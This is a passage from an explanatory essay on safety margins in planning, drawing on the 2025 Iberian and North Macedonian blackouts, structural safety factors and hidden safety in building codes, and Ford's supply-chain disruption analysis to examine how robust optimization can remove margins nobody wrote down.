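The standard emergency defense also failed. When demand exceeds generation, the frequency of the alternating current falls, and automatic systems disconnect customers to restore the balance. These systems operated in both Spain and Portugal, but the panel concluded that they could not stop a failure caused by overvoltage. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The measures against the oscillations worked as intended but raised the voltage, which is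 a real example of the trade-off in the forest models.

More plants actively controlling the voltage could have helped. According to EPRI, an electricity research institute, fewer such plants were scheduled that day than on any other day recorded in 2025. One plant had become unavailable the evening before. Gouverneur reports that the Spanish operator replaced it overnight but decided, after a security assessment in the morning, that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day.

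This partly fits the margin-consumption argument. The panel notes that conventional plants faced no economic consequence if they failed to absorb reactive power as the rules required, so they had little economic reason to provide this margin. But the panel does not say that cost-cutting explains why so few voltage-controlling plants were running.

### Was the failure foreseeable?

The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), says the combined events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". Under that criterion, a planner can check the loss of each plant in turn without considering what happens if many plants respond wrongly to the same rise in voltage.

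The association of large Spanish utilities disagrees. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the association's president blames Red Eléctrica for running the system with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from conventional plants that can help control voltage. She also says it failed to correct a known weakness despite repeated warnings. Each side has an interest in blaming the other, and the panel's task did not include assigning responsibility.

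Each side may be partly right. The panel calls the blackout the first of its kind in Europe, so planners had no earlier case to include in their scenarios. But they knew that the voltage was fluctuating and that many plants did not respond to it. The planning checks treated plant failures as separate events even though the voltage connected them.

The warning signs would not have qualified as incidents under the classification system. According to a section of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), an overvoltage counts as a violation only after 30 seconds. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds, so it did not count. None of the earlier oscillations met the criteria for an incident either.

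The account of causes is also incomplete. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not determine why some plants disconnected before the blackout, because their owners had no recordings of the faults.

### North Macedonia's known overvoltage

Less than three weeks later, overvoltage caused another blackout. At 04:59 on 18 May 2025, North Macedonia lost about 79% of its electricity demand, according to ENTSO-E's *18 May blackout in North Macedonia* (2025). Protective devices had disconnected all the transformers between the country's 400 kV network and the 110 kV network that supplies its customers.

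ENTSO-E's investigation, *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026), found that the grid operator, MEPSO, had seen overvoltage on spring and autumn nights in earlier years. Demand was low at those times, so lines carried little power and produced too much reactive power. From mid-April 2025, the voltage exceeded even the short-term limit of 440 kV almost every day. MEPSO had disconnected a line and adjusted the transformers' protection settings, but it had no shunt reactors.

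Before the blackout, regional planners judged the grid secure under the single-element rule, but only for power flows. The same analysis predicted that the voltage would exceed its limit at every 400 kV node in the country. The process for coordinating maintenance checked only whether currents would be too high. MEPSO's emergency plan concentrated on low frequency and parts of the system separating, and had no scenario for high voltage at times of low demand.

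North Macedonia's blackout was not an unmodeled contingency, because the model included voltage and predicted the problem, but nobody enforced the voltage limit. A larger uncertainty set would not have fixed this, because robust optimization protects only the constraints that the planner imposes. More generating capacity would not have helped either, because planners had confirmed that there was enough, and the danger was greatest at night, when demand was low and much of the capacity was idle.

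MEPSO's blackout also developed more slowly than Spain's, where the cascade was too fast for any manual response. The first transformers disconnected at 02:26, two and a half hours before the blackout, so MEPSO had time to reconnect them, but they disconnected again. After the blackout, MEPSO ordered a shunt reactor with automatic voltage control, which it expects to have in service by 2027.

### Cases where margins held

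We cannot use these three cases to estimate how often planning margins fail, because European rules require an expert panel only for the two most serious grades of incident. If spare capacity absorbed 19 out of 20 unexpected events, the panels would report only on the one it failed to absorb.

None of the investigators attributed the margins to a robust optimizer, so the cases don't show whether one would have done better. The robust scheduling model that Lorca, Sun and colleagues tested might have scheduled different plants, but it protects against uncertain demand, not overvoltage.

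In January 2018, severe cold disabled 15,800 MW of generation in the south-central United States, and ERCOT's demand reached 65,915 MW, then a winter record. FERC and NERC report that operators relied on voluntary reductions in demand and did not have to cut anyone off. This would count as incidental protection only if the cold was worse than planners had allowed for, which is unclear. ERCOT later used fuel problems from this event to estimate extreme outages in its worst case for 2021.

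North Macedonia's grid also survived about a month of voltages above its limits. The equipment could tolerate higher voltages than the rules allowed, and this margin protected customers night after night. But because the grid kept working, operators could treat the violations as normal rather than as a problem they needed to fix.

The clearest success came during the Texas disaster, when operators disconnected customers to control the frequency and so prevented the whole grid from collapsing. Any shortage of generation lowers the frequency, so this defense did not depend on foreseeing frozen gas wells. Spain and Portugal also had defenses that responded to falling frequency, but the danger they faced was rising voltage.

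## Safety factors and other margins set without naming a cause

Operators in Texas disconnected customers to save the grid without needing to know why the power plants had failed. Structural engineers have used safety factors, which have the same advantage, since the 19th century. A safety factor is the load a structure can carry divided by the load the engineer expects. If an engineer expects a footbridge to carry 20 tonnes and uses a safety factor of 2, the bridge can carry 40 tonnes. The extra strength helps if the crowd is larger than expected, the steel is weaker, or the calculation contains a mistake.

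### Five sources of failure

Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, lists five sources of failure that safety factors should cover, according to standard accounts of structural mechanics:

1. loads higher than expected
2. materials worse than expected
3. an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
4. failure mechanisms that nobody knows about
5. human error, for example in the design.

Engineers can often describe loads and materials with probabilities, but have little data on extremes. Suppose the strength of a type of beam averages 100 kilonewtons (kN) with a standard deviation of 15 kN, and two standard distributions, the gamma and the lognormal, fit the test results equally well. Both give a probability of about 26% that a beam is weaker than 90 kN. But the probability that it is weaker than 50 kN is about nine times as high under the gamma distribution, and a few hundred tests could not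 show which distribution is right. The last three sources are even harder to describe with probabilities, because they involve errors in the theory or in its use. Hansson doubts that a calculation could accurately correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

Engineers originally set safety factors by experience. *On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024) gives an example from Britain. The factor for reinforcing steel there was 2.0 in the early 20th century. In 1939 the British Standards Institution lowered it to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for tension because of the wartime steel shortage. After the war, engineers considered the lower values reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both.

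Most current codes use several partial safety factors. The engineer multiplies a cautious estimate of the load, $e_k$, by one factor and divides a cautious estimate of the strength, $r_k$, by another. The design must satisfy

$$\gamma_F\, e_k \le \frac{r_k}{\gamma_M}.$$

In the Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, the factor for wind loads is 1.5. Code writers usually choose the factors so that new structures are, on average, as reliable as those built to the previous code.

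A fixed factor does not shrink when forecasts improve. If a rule required the supplier to hold 15% more than its forecast of 1,000 MW, the supplier would still buy 1,150 MW after the new forecasting system cut its robust plan to 1,060 MW.

### Lifeboats for an unsinkable ship

The Titanic had 16 watertight compartments and could stay afloat with four of them flooded. Because people believed it was unsinkable, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board, and about 1,500 people died when it sank in 1912.

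Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who presents a convincing design for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis finds that the probability of sinking is extremely low and that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson argues that a good engineer should include lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong. The lifeboats protect against what decision theorists call uncertainty, where the probabilities or even the possible outcomes are unknown. The analysis leaves this out and covers only risk, where the probabilities are known.

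A defender of risk analysis could reply that the engineer should include the chance of an error. Suppose the analysis gives a probability of sinking of one in a million, and the engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then about 11 in a million, and the cost per life saved falls from a billion dollars to about 90 million. If the engineer's doubt is 10%, the cost falls to about 10 million. The decision therefore depends on a number that nobody can measure, which supports Hansson. But his argument also gives no way to decide how large a margin should be, since the same doubt would justify a second set of lifeboats in case the first failed.

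By contrast, *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that the probability of failure should replace the safety factor, because no single value of the factor has a definite meaning. Suppose a structure must carry exactly 100 kN and its strength averages 200 kN, which gives a factor of 2. If strength is normally distributed, failure is practically impossible with a standard deviation of 10 kN, but has a probability of about 2.3% with a standard deviation of 50 kN.

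Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic design and safety factors. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and compare safety measures, but most applications involve too much uncertainty to calculate an objective probability of failure. Doorn and Hansson consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability. Engineering practice seems consistent with this view. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, notes that a probabilistic approach should in principle handle every uncertainty, yet engineers still add separate requirements for robustness and quality assurance.

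### Hidden safety in building codes

Some margins are not mentioned in any rule. Building codes use simple models, and code writers often chose cautious values to compensate. Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub (2022), in *Hidden safety in structural design codes*, call the resulting extra strength hidden safety.

Suppose the code gives a wind pressure of 100 units for a site where accurate measurements would give 80. With a safety factor of 1.5, an engineer who follows the code designs for 150 units, almost 1.9 times the accurate value. An engineer who uses the measurements designs for 120. Both have applied the required factor, but the second building is weaker.

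Replacing a cautious model with an accurate one makes buildings weaker on average, which raises the risk of failure. But it also lowers that risk by putting strength where it is needed. A building code assigns the same wind pressure to a whole zone, so it can leave buildings on the windiest sites too weak even if it makes most others too strong. Measurements at each site correct this.

Teichgräber and colleagues calculated both effects for the Eurocode's wind model, which has four parts. They considered a range of typical designs in steel, concrete, timber and masonry, and assumed that the more accurate models use wind data from the site and wind-tunnel tests. The table compares the results with those of the standard model. The design value measures the strength a structure must have.

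| Part of the model replaced | Average design value | Probability of failure | Extra safety factor needed | Design value with the extra factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind pressure in the area | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Effect of terrain and height | 0.84 | 3.05 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| Effect of the building's shape | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Effect of gusts and vibration | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
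| All four | 0.62 | 4.22 | 1.20 | 0.70 |

The first two rows show why the net effect varies. The accurate values for wind pressure and for terrain and height both average about 80% of the code's values. But the code's errors vary much more from place to place for wind pressure than for terrain and height, so measuring the pressure makes up for almost all the lost strength. For terrain and height, the gain in accuracy is smaller and the probability of failure triples. The code's value for gusts and vibration has no cautious bias, so a better model only improves reliability.

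When better models replace all four parts, the average annual probability of failure rises from 3 in 100,000 to about 13 in 100,000. To correct this, Teichgräber and colleagues propose an extra safety factor for designs based on the better models. They increase it until the probability of failure, averaged over the whole range of designs, matches the average under the standard model. When all four parts are replaced, the extra factor is 1.20, which raises the total factor for wind from 1.5 to 1.8. Even with this factor, the average design value is 30% lower than under the standard model.

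This is the closest evidence from engineering practice that better modeling can remove a margin nobody had written down. But the probabilities were calculated rather than measured from actual building collapses, and they depend on assumptions about how accurate each model is. The researchers found no data on the errors of the advanced models for gusts and vibration.

The calculations also leave out human error. The correction makes buildings as reliable as before against the modeled loads, but with less strength on average, and the lost strength might have helped if a contractor used weak concrete or a truck hit a wall. The correction therefore does not restore all the incidental protection, though other requirements, such as limits on how far a building may sway, could preserve some of it.

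Teichgräber's study of road bridges found a larger effect. It covered 27 variants of a concrete highway bridge and replaced the Eurocode's traffic model with simulations based on measured traffic. The bridges needed 29% less steel on average, and the calculated probability of collapse rose by a factor of about six million. That probability was still only around one in a billion per year for a typical variant. A design error or a vehicle hitting a pier is surely much more likely, so the extra steel may be useful mainly in events that the calculation omits.

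A better model can leave hidden safety in place. In a simplified calculation, Teichgräber assumed that traffic loads on existing bridges had grown by 30% and used an advanced model to decide which bridges were still strong enough. The 69% that passed had an average probability of failure below the original target. Reassessing a bridge removes no steel from it, so these bridges kept whatever hidden safety they had left. When Teichgräber used the same model to design new bridges for the original traffic, their average probability of failure was about six times the target.

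### What a larger factor does not fix

Most structural failures come from errors in design, construction or operation, according to the 1988 review *Errors in Structural Engineering*. *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* (2021) argues that safety factors by their nature do not cover human error, which contradicts the standard list of five sources. Beeby, an engineering professor, proposes that safety depends on three independent requirements: adequate safety factors, control of the design and construction process, and robustness. Beeby suggests that the danger to people comes largely from insufficient robustness and that changing the safety factor may have little effect on that danger.

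The critics are right about large errors. If a contractor forgets the bolts in a connection, stronger beams do not help. But a safety factor of 1.5 can absorb a small error, such as underestimating the load by a fifth. As with blackouts, failure records do not show how often safety factors absorb such errors. Even investigations of real failures may not help much, because they mostly stop once they find a "human error", without looking for the conditions that led to it (Ren et al., 2024).

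Errors may also be becoming more common while designs become leaner. Lawrence (2023), of the engineering firm Arup, writes in *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority* that confidential industry reports and legal claims suggest design errors are increasing. Lawrence adds that some recent changes in design and construction, driven partly by sustainability, are inadvertently making structures less safe.

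Where extra strength costs money, a cost-minimizing design meets a required safety factor of 1.5 exactly, just as the cheapest robust plan has no margin left in its worst case. The optimizer cannot lower the factor, but if it can choose between approved load models, it can pick the one that gives the lowest load. The design then loses the hidden margin that a more conservative load model would have provided, even though it still meets the required factor.

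A safety factor also doesn't ensure that a structure can survive the loss of a part. Beck (2022), in *Optimal Design of Redundant Systems*, points out that codes set safety factors for individual members, not for the structure as a whole. Suppose a platform weighs 120 kN and hangs from steel rods that must have a combined strength of 180 kN, a safety factor of 1.5. The engineer could use one rod of 180 kN, two of 90 kN or four of 45 kN. If a hidden crack breaks one rod, the platform falls in the first two designs. In the third, the remaining rods can carry 135 kN, so the platform stays up if they share the load evenly and withstand the shock. All three designs use about the same amount of steel and meet the same safety factor, but an optimizer would select the single rod if its fittings cost less.

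### Starting from the loss of a part

Engineers can require a building to survive damage without naming the cause. In the alternate load path method, they remove a column from the model of a building and check that the rest still stands. They do not need to decide whether a truck, a gas explosion or corrosion destroyed the column. According to *Hierarchical structures for a robustness-oriented capacity design* (2015), most structural collapses result from accidental events that standard design does not consider, and several codes now use this method. Engineers can also divide a building into compartments to stop a collapse from spreading.

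Fail-safe optimization turns the requirement into a constraint. It searches for the cheapest structure that can still carry its normal loads after any damage on a specified list. *Fail-safe optimization of viscous dampers for seismic retrofitting* (2020) applies this to dampers, which absorb a building's shaking during an earthquake, because the earthquake may damage them too.

Engineers use independent barriers for a similar reason. Hansson describes Sweden's plan to put nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. If the copper fails for some unknown reason, the clay and the rock should still contain the waste. By the usual standards of risk analysis, some of these barriers would be unnecessary. Because the barriers are made of different materials, a single unknown weakness is less likely to defeat all of them than to defeat three layers of copper.

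How much redundancy is worth adding depends on how likely the parts are to fail together. Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal redundancy allocation and quality control in structural systems*, study the trade-off between adding members and checking them for gross errors. Beck and colleagues find in a related analysis that the best design has more members and inspections when members fail more often for reasons outside the structural calculation. The results depend strongly on the correlation between the members' strengths. For example, if all four rods holding the platform came from a bad batch with half the intended strength, they could carry only 90 kN together and the platform would fall.

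### Ford's suppliers

In 2011, floods in Thailand hit a company that supplied one of Ford's suppliers, and Ford had to stop worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines. Ford bought parts directly from about 4,400 sites, and its managers estimated that a traditional risk analysis of them would take two or three years, by which time it would be out of date.

In *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) describe a faster method that they developed with Ford. They remove a site from a model of the supply chain for as long as the site would need to recover, and calculate the damage if Ford responds as well as it can. They do not ask what might close the site or how likely that is. They compare the method to the structural engineer's test of removing a critical member.

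In the simplest version, site $n$ is out for a time $t_n$, and Ford solves

$$\text{minimize } \sum_j f_j\, l_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad l_j + \sum_{i \ne n} y_{ij} \ge d_j t_n - s_j, \qquad \sum_j y_{ij} \le c_i t_n,$$

with no negative quantities. Here $l_j$ is the number of vehicles of type $j$ that Ford cannot supply, and $f_j$ is the profit on each. The demand per day is $d_j$, and $s_j$ is the stock. Each remaining site $i$ produces $y_{ij}$ vehicles of type $j$ and has a daily capacity of $c_i$. A larger version follows the parts through several stages of production.

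Suppose a factory makes 100 cars a day, each with one sensor. It has 600 sensors in stock, and a backup supplier can deliver 40 a day. If the main supplier is out for 14 days, the factory needs 1,400 sensors but has only $600 + 14 \times 40 = 1{,}160$, so it loses 240 cars. The factory can run for ten days without losing any cars, because its stock falls by 60 sensors a day. Simchi-Levi and colleagues call this period the time to survive. It is useful when suppliers are too optimistic about how quickly they would recover. If the main supplier promises to recover in nine days, the factory's managers should check that estimate carefully, but a promise of two days leaves a margin of eight days.

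The researchers examined 4,534 sites. Losing any one of 2,773 of them would not have reduced production, while losing any one of 408 would have had a very high impact. The damage did not correlate with how much Ford spent at a site. One risk Ford had overlooked was a cheap sensor needed in many vehicles. The researchers identified about 1,500 sites that deserved more attention, where a two-week stoppage could cost from several hundred thousand dollars to $2.5 billion in revenue, and more than 400 that Ford was monitoring although their loss would have done little harm.

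These figures are good evidence that asking about consequences can reveal dangers that a list of likely causes or important suppliers would miss. But they come from a model, and the study does not compare them with losses from later disruptions.

The method can also lead a company to reduce its margin. Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest that a long time to survive may indicate excess stock, which a company could cut to save money. If the main sensor supplier can reliably recover in seven days, the factory needs only 420 of its 600 sensors, and the other 180 seem unnecessary. But if a flood closes both suppliers, 600 sensors last six days and 420 last only about four. The 180 sensors seemed unnecessary because Ford's analysis removed one site at a time. The model can remove several sites together, but someone has to specify which ones.

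### Removal as a constraint in a robust model

The supplier can add the same kind of rule to its robust plan. Let $x_i$ be the capacity of plant $i$ and $U$ the demand set with a budget of 15. To survive the loss of any $k$ plants, the supplier requires

$$\sum_{i \notin S} x_i \ \ge\ \sum_{j=1}^{25} d_j \quad \text{for every } d \in U \text{ and every set } S \text{ of at most } k \text{ plants}.$$

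The highest total demand in $U$ is 1,150 MW. To meet that demand after losing any one plant, the supplier needs 1,200 MW of capacity if every plant has 50 MW, but 1,400 MW (seven plants) if every plant has 200 MW. This requirement makes relying on a few large plants more expensive, which favors spreading capacity over smaller ones.

With $k = 1$, the plan does not cover the relay fault, which disconnects four 50 MW plants. With $k = 4$, the supplier has to buy 1,350 MW and is safe even if demand in 15 zones is at its highest. It would need the same amount if it had listed the relay fault, but the rule also covers a fire, a strike or any other event that stops up to four plants, even if nobody thought of it. This is an improvement on widening the demand ranges. A similar constraint for each line would protect zone 12, as the grid's single-element rule does.

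The supplier still has to choose $k$. The plan with 1,350 MW uses 27 plants, and if they all run the same control software, one fault could stop them all. Instead of choosing a number, the supplier could group plants that share software, a gas pipeline or a transmission line, and require the plan to survive the loss of any one group. It would need to know what the plants share, but not how those shared things might fail.

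That is often easier to find out, but some connections are hard to see. Ford had good information about its direct suppliers but much less about the suppliers behind them, which could be several layers deep. Two direct suppliers that look independent may buy a part from the same factory, and a planner who doesn't know this will count one as a backup for the other.

Removing a part from the model also assumes that a failed part stops working. A company that keeps delivering faulty brakes can do more harm than one that delivers none. In Spain, many power plants kept running but did not respond to the rising voltage. To protect against such failures, the planner has to describe what a part might do wrong, which brings back much of the difficulty of listing causes.
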